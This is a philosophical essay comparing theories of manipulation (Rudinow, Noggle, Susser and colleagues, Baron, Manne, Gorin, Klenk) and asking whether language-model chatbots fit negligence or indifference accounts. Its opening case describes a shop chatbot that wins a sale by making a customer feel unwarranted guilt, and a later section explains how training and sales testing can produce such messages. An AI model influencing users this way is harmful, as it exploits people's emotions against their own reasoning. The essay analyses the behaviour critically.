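# Manipulation without intent to mislead: negligence and indifference-to-reasons accounts, and whether language models fit them

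## What a theory of manipulation must explain

Manipulation is a form of influence that philosophers usually distinguish from rational persuasion and coercion. Standard examples are guilt trips, flattery, nagging and emotional blackmail. For a long time philosophers discussed it mostly in passing, for instance in medical ethics, where many people hold that a patient's consent does not count if a doctor manipulated the patient into giving it. Theories of manipulation itself are mostly less than fifty years old. Most of them focus on what the manipulator intends, though a smaller and newer group focuses on what the manipulator does not care about. The difference has begun to matter in practice because much of the influence people now encounter comes from software that may not intend anything.

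In an invented case, a woman looking at child car seats in an online shop tells the shop's chatbot that the seat she owns is fine and that she probably won't buy another. The chatbot replies that many parents say they would never forgive themselves if they had put off buying a better seat and something happened. She buys the seat. Nobody at the shop wrote that sentence or wanted her to believe anything false. The shop had asked for a friendly assistant that helps visitors complete a purchase, tried several versions and kept the one that sold the most.

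Many people would call the message manipulative, but it is hard to say what makes it so when nobody is lying. Simpler software already produces such cases. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes A/B testing tools that show visitors different versions of a web page and then automatically publish the one that sells the most. That version may contain a "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices they would otherwise not make. Klenk thinks that whoever set up the test can have acted manipulatively even if they cared only about sales.

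### Between persuasion and coercion

Rational persuasion means offering someone reasons and leaving the decision to them, as a shop assistant does by comparing crash-test results for a customer. Coercion uses force, or a threat so serious that nobody could reasonably be expected to refuse. A shop assistant who locks the door until the customer pays is coercing the customer. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a case between the two in 1986, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reproduces. A doctor lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such in-between cases as manipulation.

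This gives a scale with manipulation in the middle, where the car-seat message belongs because it contains neither an argument nor a threat. But the middle also includes much that nobody would call manipulation. People who dress up for a job interview are not giving the interviewer a reason to hire them, and they are not forcing anyone either. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* illustrates how large this grey area is with a mental health assistant that appeals to social stereotypes. Learning that the assistant's influence is neither persuasion nor coercion tells us little about what it is doing to its patients. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that philosophers do not understand persuasion and coercion very well either, so a definition of manipulation as "neither of those" is unclear wherever they are.

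Even writers who agree on much else have trouble separating manipulation from coercion. Most hold that manipulated people still act voluntarily in some sense, and that coerced people do so much less. But Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation with force added. A year later, Jongepier and Klenk said that much the same theory has the advantage of distinguishing the two. They argued that a robber does care about reasons, because a threat works only on someone who can see it as a reason to hand over the wallet. The two positions are hard to reconcile, at least for ordinary threats.

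### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the *identification question* of which forms of influence are manipulative from the *evaluation question* of when and why manipulation is immoral. People who agree that the car-seat message was manipulative could still disagree about whether the shop did anything wrong.

Manipulation can seem justified. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to find out where a bomb is hidden seems to be manipulating the terrorist, and seems right to do so. One explanation is that there is always some moral reason against manipulation, which saving lives can outweigh. Another is that manipulation is presumed wrong, but some situations cancel the presumption altogether, as a game of poker does for bluffing. Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, since people constantly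 use mild forms of it to put each other at ease.

How we define manipulation limits what we can say about when it is wrong. Anyone who defines it as all influence besides persuasion and coercion, and adds that it is always wrong, must conclude that offering reasons is the only decent way to influence anybody. The philosopher Allen Wood has pressed a different objection to building wrongness into the definition. People say that a social media platform does wrong *because* it manipulates its users, and that explanation would be nearly empty if "manipulates" already meant "influences wrongly". Klenk therefore uses the word without a built-in verdict. This also helps his theory, which counts a great deal of ordinary selling as manipulative and would look far too harsh if the label implied wrongdoing, as it usually does in everyday speech.

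A second distinction is between what an influencer does and what happens to the target, since "manipulation" can refer to either. The *influencer* is whoever or whatever does the influencing, the *target* is whoever is being influenced, and the *means of influence* is the method used, such as an argument, a guilt trip or a countdown timer. Suppose a car seller tries to get a buyer to spend more by asking them to imagine their colleagues' envy. If the buyer sees through the trick and isn't swayed, nobody has been manipulated, but the seller has still done something that would have counted as manipulative had it worked.

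It may also be possible for a person to be manipulated without anyone or anything manipulating them. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago, who deceives Othello into murderous jealousy, turns out to be a machine. Whatever was wrong with how Othello formed his beliefs would still be wrong. So the woman who bought the car seat might have been manipulated even if the chatbot was incapable of manipulating, and deciding whether she was manipulated would not settle how to judge the chatbot or the shop.

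### Intention, recklessness, negligence and indifference

Theories of manipulation that don't require an intention to mislead use terms from law and everyday blame, not always carefully. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, strictly defines three of the relevant states of mind, all of which can occur when a driver changes lanes.

A driver who swerves to force another car off the road acts with *intention*. A driver who knows that a car may be alongside, and moves over anyway to save a minute, is *reckless*, which the Model Penal Code defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A beginner who forgets to look over one shoulder is *negligent*, because they should have thought of the risk but didn't. Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, gives nearly the same example of ordinary negligence. He also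 notes that negligence depends almost entirely on how far the person fell short of an outside standard of reasonable care, whereas intention depends entirely on what was in the person's mind.

*Indifference*, by contrast, concerns what does and does not explain a choice. A driver who always takes whichever gap gets him home soonest is indifferent to whether the car behind has to brake, because that plays no part in his choice. He is indifferent even if nobody has to brake on most evenings, and even if he studies his mirrors carefully to find the fastest gap. Many manipulators also plan closely, so Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, gave up his earlier word "careless", which made people think of someone lazy. Elsewhere he compares the attitude with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is saying something without caring whether it is true, whereas a liar wants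 to pass on something false.

It is unsettled whether indifference belongs among the mental states the law recognizes. Simons asks whether "culpable indifference" should be added to the Code's hierarchy of mental states, and notes that the drafters had already reintroduced "extreme indifference" for one type of murder.

Whether a chatbot counts as manipulative can depend on whether manipulation is defined as negligent, reckless or indifferent influence. If it is negligent influence, the influencer must have fallen short of a standard of care, and it is not obvious that a shop owes its customers any care about how they come to buy. Jongepier and Klenk recognize this difficulty and leave open whether influence can be manipulation where no such standard applies. If manipulation is reckless influence, the influencer must have been aware of a risk, which is a lot to assume about a chatbot. Indifference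 requires neither a duty nor awareness of risk, so it is the easiest of the three to apply to machines, but also the most likely to include influence that isn't manipulative.

### An aim without an intention to mislead

Nobody intended to mislead the woman in the shop, but the influence on her may not have been an accident. A very tall person may intimidate others just by entering a room, without meaning to. Someone who shouts "Hold the door!" wants a particular person to do a particular thing, but isn't misleading them. Klenk uses the shout to illustrate the purpose his theory requires, which is an aim to have some effect on another person.

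Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two demands that are easily confused. The general demand is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them. The specific demand is that the manipulator must have an intention with a certain content, for example that the target should end up with a false belief or an unjustified emotion. A theory can drop the specific demand and keep the general one. As evidence for the general demand, they cite an apology imagined by Marcia Baron, in which someone is sorry for having manipulated a friend but adds that they had no idea they were doing so. That apology does sound strange, but a slightly different one sounds quite ordinary: "I wanted you to stay, and I didn't think about how I was going about it." This speaker had an aim but gave no thought to the means and had no intention to mislead.

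Klenk also describes the A/B test this way. Its user aimed at the effect on visitors, and only the way of producing it was unintended. In the car-seat case, the shop wanted a sale but left the means open, and the means turned out to be guilt. The carelessness accounts of manipulation start from this combination of aiming to influence someone and disregarding whether the means shows them any reasons.

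It is less clear whether the chatbot has an aim of its own. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post on video recommendations, treats the claim that the recommender system "wants" people to keep watching as a metaphor, but one with a basis in fact, because the system is optimised for the time people spend on the site. The influence is then non-accidental even if no one intended it. The theories disagree about whether that is enough for manipulation.

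### What revealing a reason involves

Here, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing, believing or feeling something. A car seat's good crash-test results are a reason to buy it. A jingle may be just as effective at getting someone to buy the seat, but it doesn't count in favour of buying it. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works.

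A means of influence is *reason-revealing* when it helps the target to see and respond to reasons that bear on what the influencer wants. Such reasons can exist even when the means of influence does not reveal them. Klenk gives the example of parents who know that a child has reason to do something but choose whatever method gets it done, because the child is too young to follow the explanation. Similarly, the car-seat customer may have good reason to replace her old seat, perhaps because it has been in a collision. A question about the seat's age and history would have helped her see that reason, but the message about unforgiving parents did not.

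A person can reveal a reason without speaking calmly or giving an argument. A passenger who screams at a driver about to hit something draws attention to an excellent reason to brake when there is no time to deliberate. Anger is a rational response to injustice. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs appeal to the viewer's feelings, but they are not obviously manipulative, even for smokers who already knew the facts. The test is whether the emotion fits the situation and directs attention to something relevant in it. Fear on learning that one's car seat has been recalled passes this test, but guilt over an accident that has not happened fails it when felt by a parent who has neglected nothing. The wording alone seldom shows whether an appeal is manipulative. Klenk observes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of a fair complaint.

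Any theory that relies on the idea of revealing reasons faces two difficulties. First, according to an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia, "reason" has too many meanings, among them objective and subjective, moral and prudential. If a mother wrongly believes that her seat has been recalled, she has a subjective reason to replace it but perhaps no objective one, and the theory must specify which kind of reason a message should reveal. Second, if appeals to emotion can count as rational, the theory needs a way to tell good appeals from bad ones, which is close to the question that the definition of manipulation was supposed to answer. Klenk himself lists what it takes to reveal reasons among the open questions.

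The other difficulty is pressure, because an influencer can create a reason and then display it openly. If a shop's price really will go up in ten minutes, a countdown timer shows the customer a true and relevant fact, but the shop has just created that fact to hurry her. Sulking and emotional blackmail work in a similar way, since they make refusal unpleasant and make that consequence obvious. A theory that treats manipulation as a failure to reveal reasons needs to account for influencers who reveal reasons they created.

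### How a language model comes to speak to a customer

The sentence the customer read was the product of several stages of work, most of them done outside the shop. A developer first trains a neural network to predict the next small piece of text across an enormous body of writing, from which the network learns how people explain, sell, console and nag. Next, in preference training, people or other models standing in for them rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the network to produce more of what they rate highly. Raters may favour an answer because it is well reasoned or because it is pleasant to read. Developers also train models on tasks where success is easy to check, such as writing working code. The shop, as the operator, adds standing instructions that the model receives before the customer types anything, for example to be warm and to help visitors complete their purchase.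 Finally, the shop deploys the model inside a product, where it may have access to the customer's order history. The shop then compares versions by their sales and updates the instructions or the model accordingly. Klenk wrote at the start of 2024 that applications like ChatGPT could not yet tune their output towards any goal except predicting text. That was too narrow even then, since OpenAI had used preference training on ChatGPT before releasing it in 2022. Pressure to sell can enter through the ratings, the instructions or the comparison of sales figures, and nobody has to ask at any of these points whether a message gives the customer a reason to buy.

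## Manipulation as an intention to trick or to hide, from 1978 onwards

On an *intention-based account* of manipulation, an influencer manipulates only if they intend to produce some fault in the target or to keep the target from noticing the influence. Such accounts deal well with swindlers and schemers, but they have more trouble with people who nag, sulk or threaten, because those people usually do it openly.

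### Deception, weakness and bad reasons

Joel Rudinow published one of the earliest accounts in 1978. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) retells one of its cases. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to take him in after a fight with his wife, and the admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to admit him. Half an hour later, the police bring him back after talking him down, and the clinic admits him. Rudinow thought it obvious that Smith had manipulated both the officer and the police.

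Rudinow first defined attempted manipulation as trying to influence someone's behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at a weakness that is supposed to leave the target unable to resist. That made pressure redundant, so his final definition mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

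The deception clause fits the police, who take Smith for a suicide risk. It can't fit the officer, who heard the plan from Smith himself. The weakness clause would have to cover her, but it is a stretch to say a clinic shows weakness when it won't turn away a man who has just come down from a water tower. Noggle thinks the case conflates changing someone's state of mind with changing the situation they have to deal with. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he was reluctant to call changing the situation manipulation at all and suggested "maneuvering" instead. He compared maneuvering to herding cattle and manipulation to riding a horse.

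Claudia Mills (1995), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a manipulator as someone who tries to change another person's beliefs and desires by offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones, while knowing that they are bad or faulty. A politician fits this definition if they predict economic collapse if a rival wins, while knowing that the rival's plans would do modest harm at worst. A politician who takes credit for a popular law after lobbying against it also fits.

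Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, objects that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons. Bill learns that he and his colleague Ben are both candidates for a promotion. He gives Ben several good reasons to leave the company, never mentions the promotion, and gets it when Ben resigns. Bill seems to have manipulated Ben, though every reason he gave was good. Mills might answer that Bill was offering a bad argument, namely that these reasons settled the matter, but then the disguise lies in what Bill left out, not in the reasons he gave.

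Noggle objected instead that some manipulators offer no reasons at all. According to a well-known story, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true and this was really conditioning, the students changed his behaviour without persuading him of anything.

### Noggle's three levers

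Noggle wanted a definition that would cover Skinner's students as well as liars. He pictured the manipulator as adjusting a person's three "psychological levers", which are belief, desire and emotion. People try to keep each of these in line with certain ideals. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions further from those ideals, which few people fully meet to begin with. Philosophers now usually call this the *trickery account*.

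Each lever has its own ideal. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to them if and only if they are relevant to the situation. Someone who floods a customer with accurate but irrelevant facts therefore acts manipulatively without saying anything false. Desires should match what the person believes they have most reason to do. A tempted person's desires fall short of this ideal because the person knows which option is better, and Skinner's did because he had no reason to want to be near the door. Emotions should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation, and make things stand out only as much as they matter.

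The requirement about emotions is easy to miss because a reasonable emotion can still be out of place. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is afraid that her employer is about to lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays, Jack reminds her of the possible layoffs, hoping that anxiety will make her easier to bully into agreeing. Her anxiety about her job is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whose family they should visit.

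Noggle's definition treats all of Iago's manipulation in *Othello* as one project, since at each step Iago is trying to get Othello to believe, notice or feel something that he shouldn't. Iago convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful with Cassio, and Othello kills her. Iago does much of this without an outright lie. His insinuations make Othello suspicious, which changes what Othello treats as evidence, so a misplaced handkerchief in Cassio's possession, which he would normally have ignored, looks damning. Iago keeps drawing his attention to whatever supports the suspicion, and finally works on the resulting jealousy. A definition in terms of deception would cover the false belief about Desdemona, but it would account less well for the handkerchief, which really was in Cassio's hands, or for Othello's rage.

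### Whose standard counts

No procedure determines which facts are relevant to a decision, and reasonable people disagree about whether an insult calls for anger or mere annoyance. Noggle therefore had to say whose ideals the manipulator is trying to violate. He chose the influencer's own standard over the target's and over an objective one. On his account, whether Iago manipulates Othello depends on whether Iago himself thinks Othello's jealousy is unwarranted.

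Noggle had two reasons for this. The first is the parallel with lying. A person who asserts what they believe to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Likewise, if Desdemona had been unfaithful without Iago's knowing it, Iago would still have been manipulating Othello. The second is that influencers can always know what they think is ideal for someone, but they may not know what is objectively appropriate or what the target would consider appropriate. Noggle saw little point in forbidding people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it. The target's standard has a further drawback, because by the end of *Othello*, Othello thinks his jealousy entirely justified, and anyone using his standard would first have to undo what Iago has done to his judgement.

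The influencer's standard also explains why the same technique can be manipulative in one case and not in another. Someone who vividly describes starving children so that the listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves isn't manipulating the listener. Neither is a therapist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs, though the method may be the one Skinner's students used.

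The drawback is that sincerity becomes a complete defence against the charge of manipulation. On this account, a racist who stirs up fears he thinks justified does not act manipulatively, and neither does a child who sulks because he believes that his wishes matter more than anyone else's. Gillian Brock objected to Noggle that a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion is a counterexample. Noggle maintained his view, comparing the advertiser to an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat and is wrong but not lying. He added that the sincere racist may well be worse than a manipulative one, though not because of manipulation. Anne Barnhill and Jason Hanna avoid the problem by measuring the fault objectively, but they lose the parallel with lying.

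The shop that sold the car seat would not count as manipulative either, because nobody there had thought about the customer's guilt at all, let alone expected it to be excessive.

### Hiding the influence

Other philosophers think manipulation depends on concealment. Rudinow had already remarked that persuasion and coercion seem open, whereas manipulation seems more mysterious. In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea by defining manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of.

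If manipulation is hidden influence, the target must be unaware of how, or to what end, someone is steering their decision, and the influencer must intend to hide this and succeed. The message itself can be in plain view, as an advertisement is. Nor is influence hidden just because the target doesn't understand the psychology behind it. Someone who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may know nothing about how fear affects decisions, but can easily work out that health officials are trying to scare people off smoking. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum ask us to suppose that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the pictures so that people would drink instead of smoking. The pictures would be the same, but the ordinary assumption about why they are there would be false, and smokers would rightly feel manipulated.

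In Radim Belohrad's and Gregory Whitfield's accounts, manipulators need to hide only their intentions. Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Whitfield requires only methods that obscure the influencer's intentions and make them deniable.

None of these views requires a fault. Suppose your friends know that you plan to spend the evening drinking, which you agree is a bad idea, and they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count this as manipulation, even if you end up with true and relevant beliefs and make the better decision to stay at home. On Noggle's account it is closer to good advice. Noggle does count Satan's temptation of Christ as manipulation, whereas Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's view would not, because Christ was well aware of what Satan was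 doing.

The hidden-influence view has a clear advantage in separating manipulation from coercion, because on this view a manipulator needs the target to miss something, while a robber needs the victim to notice the gun. Klenk grants this but thinks the view has the wrong consequences. If manipulation has to stay hidden, then no manipulation took place if the target saw through it, even by luck. Whether the influencer manipulated would depend on how alert the target was. Klenk worries that this could put part of the blame on inattentive victims, and that governments would favor educating the public over restraining the people trying to influence it.

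Defenders could require only an *attempt* to hide the influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum prefer to say that manipulation has to succeed, though they also criticise "manipulative practices", strategies that one should expect to result in manipulation. That answers most of the worry about blame, but it doesn't help with influence that nobody is trying to hide.

### Four cases that cause trouble

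In a case that Klenk quotes from Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. Over a weekend together he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels the trip. Janice can see what her father wants and how he is trying to get it, so his influence does not meet the requirement that manipulation be hidden.

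Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum accept that conclusion. They argue that someone who knows that another person is making them feel guilty either cannot resist, and is coerced, or can resist and doesn't, and has been moved by a bad reason but still made their own decision. The first half is hard to believe about Janice, since giving in to a reproachful parent is not much like giving in to a robber. The second half is more plausible, but it implies that guilt trips and nagging are never manipulation when the target recognises them, and these are among the first examples of manipulation most people would give.

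Noggle's account has trouble with Janice for a different reason. Barnhill specifies that Mike thinks it appropriate for Janice to feel extremely guilty. He therefore isn't leading her astray by his own standard, and Noggle would have to treat him like the sincere sulker. Noggle could still say that Mike manipulates Janice if Mike knows that "sick with fear" is an exaggeration, because Mike would then be trying to give her a false belief. Barnhill's definition handles the case more easily, if the guilt really is excessive and cancelling is the kind of thing that tends not to serve Janice's interests. Dunstan, who defends a version of the trickery account, separates a guilt trip from warranted guilt in much the same way, by asking whether the target has done something wrong.

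In Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Mark is a terrible cook who takes rejection badly, and he tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. Mark hides nothing here either. If he means it, Carola's belief that he may hurt himself is true, her alarm is justified, and her desire to eat a bad lunch to stop him is sensible. Klenk concludes that Mark is not trying to make her fall short of any ideal.

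Noggle's best answer would probably draw on his treatment of sulking. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that her sympathy will lead her to give his wishes more weight than they deserve. Mark might be using Carola's fear in the same way, to make a lunch matter far more to her than it should. The comparison is imperfect, because Hansel's taste in food is no more important after he sulks, whereas a serious threat of self-harm does deserve great weight once it is made. Rudinow's definition handles Mark better, if we are willing to call Carola's concern for her husband a weakness. One could also say that Mark is coercing Carola rather than manipulating her. That would remove the counterexample, but not everyone would agree that emotional blackmail is coercion.

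Peer pressure is a less clear case than Klenk suggests. Taylor hates drinking but needs a cheap place to live, ends up in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily, and feels he has to join in to keep his room. He understands his situation, and drinking may be a reasonable choice for someone who can't afford to live elsewhere, so the case involves neither concealment nor an induced fault. But the example doesn't identify anyone who is trying to make Taylor drink. A defender could fairly say he is under pressure but nobody is manipulating him.

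Dunstan gives a better-specified case. Sarah is cutting down on alcohol, and her friend Percy, who finds her dull when sober, keeps buying her drinks and calls her ungrateful when she declines. If Percy knows the accusation is unfair, he is trying to make her feel guilt that doesn't fit the situation, so Noggle's definition applies. It doesn't apply if he believes she is being rude, though the effect on Sarah would be much the same. Noggle could also classify the social penalty for refusing as maneuvering, like Smith's water tower. But peer pressure is a standard example of manipulation. Noggle himself lists it as one in his Stanford Encyclopedia article, where he admits that such tactics don't seem to involve trickery.

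In the last case, the manager of a school cafeteria puts the healthy food where he knows children will take more of it. The hidden-influence view can explain this case fairly well. The salad is in plain sight, but the children probably don't realise why it was put there. If they could easily work out the reason, or if the manager put up a sign explaining it, the influence would no longer be hidden. The trickery account has trouble with this case, because the manager wants the children to eat what he thinks they have good reason to eat.

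A defender of the trickery account can say that the manager still intends to cause a fault as a step towards healthy eating. He wants the children to notice the salad because of its position, and its position is no reason to eat it. Noggle allowed in 1996 that someone can manipulate a person into a worse state on the way to a better one. Klenk replies that the manager aims at healthy eating, and that any fault in how the children choose is a side effect. That seems too quick, since the arrangement works by drawing attention to the salad for an irrelevant reason. But the manager needn't think of this as a fault. The dispute therefore depends on whether a manipulator must aim at a *faulty* state of mind or only at a particular state of mind that happens to be faulty, which, as Klenk points out, the trickery account leaves open. If the manipulator must aim at a fault as such, most cafeteria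 managers don't manipulate anyone, but if he needn't, the account loses much of its appeal to a devious intention.

### Adding more norms

Defenders of the trickery account could respond to these cases by adding to the list of norms that a manipulator tries to make people break. Klenk argues that this would cost the account its unity. He also asks what its defenders could say about a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes with sound arguments for protecting it. The voters have responded well to good arguments, so they haven't broken any of Noggle's norms.

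A norm that voters ought not to act on insincere influence would make the account nearly circular, since manipulation would then be, more or less, the attempt to make people violate a norm against being manipulated. The norm could instead apply to the politician, for example that one should be honest about one's motives. This avoids the circularity, but it is a different kind of norm from the requirement that a voter's beliefs be true. The account would then have one kind of standard for targets and another for influencers, connected only by the fact that a manipulator violates one or the other. Klenk thinks that saying manipulators intend to violate norms tells us very little, since every case of manipulation violates some norm. He also thinks a norm for the influencer would be enough by itself, so the account could drop Noggle's norms for the target.

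The argument from unity depends on manipulation being a single thing. Rudinow's definition already contained an "or", and people who think trickery and pressure are different could accept such a definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word has no necessary conditions, only a loose collection of features such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on impulses, so a longer list would not be a problem for her. Noggle is less willing to give up on unity, and his later Mistake Account tries to explain trickery and pressure in the same way.

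Klenk's point about aims is harder to avoid, because it would apply even to a list that covered every case. An intention-based account requires manipulators to aim at violating the norm, whichever norm that is. The politician wants to be elected, not to be dishonest about her motives, and would presumably be just as happy to win honestly.

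## From intending a fault to caring too little, 1992 to 2014

The politician who would be just as happy to win honestly has an aim but doesn't particularly care how she reaches it. Noggle's definition doesn't cover that attitude, but other philosophers had begun to describe it before he published. In 1992, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver characterised manipulators partly by what they stop trying to do. Over the next two decades, Marcia Baron, Kate Manne and Moti Gorin described manipulation in ways that required less plotting.

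### Giving up on good faith

According to Kligman and Culver, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, influencing a person B becomes manipulative when the influencer's primary intent is "no longer to convince B, in a good faith manner" that the proposed action fits B's own rational assessment of the outcome. The manipulator instead tries to engineer B's agreement by deliberately putting pressure on whichever of B's motives seem easiest to influence. Suppose a doctor explains twice why a patient should take a drug, gets nowhere, and starts sighing about how disappointed the patient's family will be. The doctor still wants the patient to take the drug, and may be right about it, but is no longer trying to show the patient that taking it makes sense.

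Kligman and Culver's definition mentions neither false beliefs nor concealment, so it can cover Janice's father and his open guilt trip. It has trouble with mixed motives, because an influencer who mostly wants to convince but adds a little pressure still has a good-faith primary intent. It also requires the pressure to be "deliberate and calculated", which excludes someone who sulks all evening without planning to get anything out of it, even though that person has given up on good faith. The definition is therefore only partly about what is missing from the influencer's attitude, because it still requires a scheme.

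### Too much steering, too little concern

In *Manipulativeness*, Baron (2003) treated manipulativeness as a vice of character. She used Aristotle's model, in which a virtue lies between two opposite vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. Manipulativeness is the vice of excess in influencing other people. A person can go wrong in how much they steer others, and also in whom they steer, when, how and for what ends. Someone with the opposite vice keeps helpful advice to themselves or lets a drunk guest drive home.

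Baron's idea of manipulation was broad. In *Manipulation*, a review of a later collection on the subject, Moore (2016) lists lies, false promises and browbeating among the methods that Baron and philosophers with similar views count as manipulative. Baron also includes arranging the circumstances or the people around the target, which Noggle had preferred to call maneuvering.

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that an excess of influence need not be manipulation. A robber influences people too much, and so does someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has the right to decide alone and has asked them to stop. This would be a serious problem if Baron had been defining manipulation, but she said that her subject was the trait. Her paper contributes the idea that a manipulator's fault can be influencing people too much. A person can have this vice without wanting anyone to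 believe something false, by caring too much about getting their way.

Baron turned to individual acts in a 2014 chapter, *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation*. "Mens rea" is the legal term for the mental part of an offence. Baron holds that the mental part of manipulation is an intent to get another person to do something, together with insufficient concern for that person as an agent. Harrison (2015) adds in *Manipulation*, another review of the collection, that Baron does not require the intent to be conscious or to be an intent to manipulate. An intent to influence someone is enough if the influencer is reckless, or worse, in pursuing it.

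The words "as an agent" matter because Janice's father is very concerned about her safety but not about whether she makes up her own mind about New York. Baron can therefore count him as manipulative without showing, as Noggle's account would have required, that he thinks her guilt excessive. The same goes for Percy, who keeps pressing drinks on a friend who is trying to cut down, even if he sincerely believes she is being rude. A robber also lacks concern for the other person's agency, but a mental element does not have to distinguish one offence from another by itself. For example, both theft and robbery involve an intention to take someone's property.

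### Recklessness, negligence or neither

Criminal law often combines an intention with something weaker. A person who buys a cheap bicycle in a pub intends to buy it, but may only suspect that it is stolen. The Model Penal Code allows for this by letting the required state of mind vary between the elements of a single offence. Baron's manipulator similarly intends the effect, but has some lesser fault in how they produce it.

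"Recklessness" describes that lesser fault well when the influencer sees the danger. A man who realises that his crying will stop his partner from thinking clearly, and cries anyway to win the argument, is reckless in the Code's sense. But many people who nag or sulk have never thought about the risk. A wider notion that English law used from the early 1980s until 2003 comes closer to what Baron needs. Under it, people could be reckless about damaging property if they had given no thought to an obvious risk.

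Negligence requires no awareness, but it also covers people who care a great deal. Suppose a considerate husband tells his wife about his awful week and then asks her for a favour, without noticing how hard he has made it for her to refuse. He may have been negligent about the pressure he put on her, but it would be harsh to say that he had too little concern for her as an agent, since he would probably be horrified to learn what he had done. Baron's account is about caring too little, which is different from failing to notice.

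So the best answer is probably neither. In *Culpable Indifference*, Simons (2014) asks whether the law's standard hierarchy of mental states focuses too much on what people knew and too little on what they wanted. Insufficient concern belongs with what people wanted. Like negligence, though, it implies a standard, because calling concern "insufficient" means that some amount would have been enough. Poker players presumably owe each other less concern than spouses do. Anyone who applies Baron's account has to decide how much concern the influencer owed before deciding whether the influence was manipulative, so identifying manipulation requires some moral judgement.

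### Motives the influencer cannot see

If the intent need not be conscious, people can manipulate without knowing it. Kate Manne explored this possibility in *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive*, her chapter in the same 2014 collection. In one of her examples, Joan gives lavish gifts to relatives who neglect her, and the gifts make them feel guilty. Joan may sincerely believe she is only being generous. But if the gifts became more extravagant each time somebody missed a visit, her relatives could reasonably suspect that generosity was not her only motive.

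Joan is a difficult case for an intention-based account. She has no plan to make anyone feel an unwarranted emotion, at least none that she could report. Her relatives' guilt may also be entirely warranted, since they have neglected her. Baron's account fits her better, if we can credit her with an unacknowledged wish to get them to visit. If a cousin eventually persuaded Joan that she had this wish, she might make the apology that Baron thought strange.

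Moore notes that Manne draws on fiction written from the manipulator's point of view. Neal, the narrator of David Foster Wallace's short story "Good Old Neon", is convinced that practically everything he has ever done was meant to create an impression on other people, and his sessions with a psychoanalyst turn into one more performance. Unlike Joan, who sees no manipulative motive where others might see one, he finds one everywhere. He could be wrong too, because someone who looks hard enough for a selfish motive behind a kind act can usually find one, and finding it doesn't prove that it produced the act.

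So neither a sincere denial nor a sincere confession establishes whether somebody manipulated. This weakens one of Noggle's reasons for using the influencer's own standard, which was that influencers can always know what they consider ideal for the target. Joan may know what her relatives ought to feel without knowing that she is trying to make them feel it. But allowing unconscious motives also makes an accusation of manipulation easier to make and harder to rebut. Besides guilty relatives and an expensive present, there has to be some evidence that the guilt helps explain why Joan gives, such as her losing interest in presents once the visits resume.

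### Manipulating with sound arguments

Baron and Manne relaxed the requirements on the manipulator's state of mind. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, instead questioned the view that manipulation must bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. He thought this view was dominant and found versions of it in Mills and in Baron's 2003 paper. He considered increasingly generous interpretations of it and offered a counterexample to each.

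Manipulators need not bypass reasoning altogether. In one example, Jones, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists, quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. His plan depends on their reasoning, because they have to infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

A defender can reply that Jones subverted the voters' reasoning, but must then explain what subverting involves. It can't always mean stirring up emotions or compulsions that interfere with thinking. Gorin imagines a doctor who has already decided not to give a dying ninety-year-old patient an expensive treatment she adamantly wants. To avoid upsetting her, the doctor tells her truthfully that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 percent do, and she "refuses". The doctor has only exploited a bias the patient already had.

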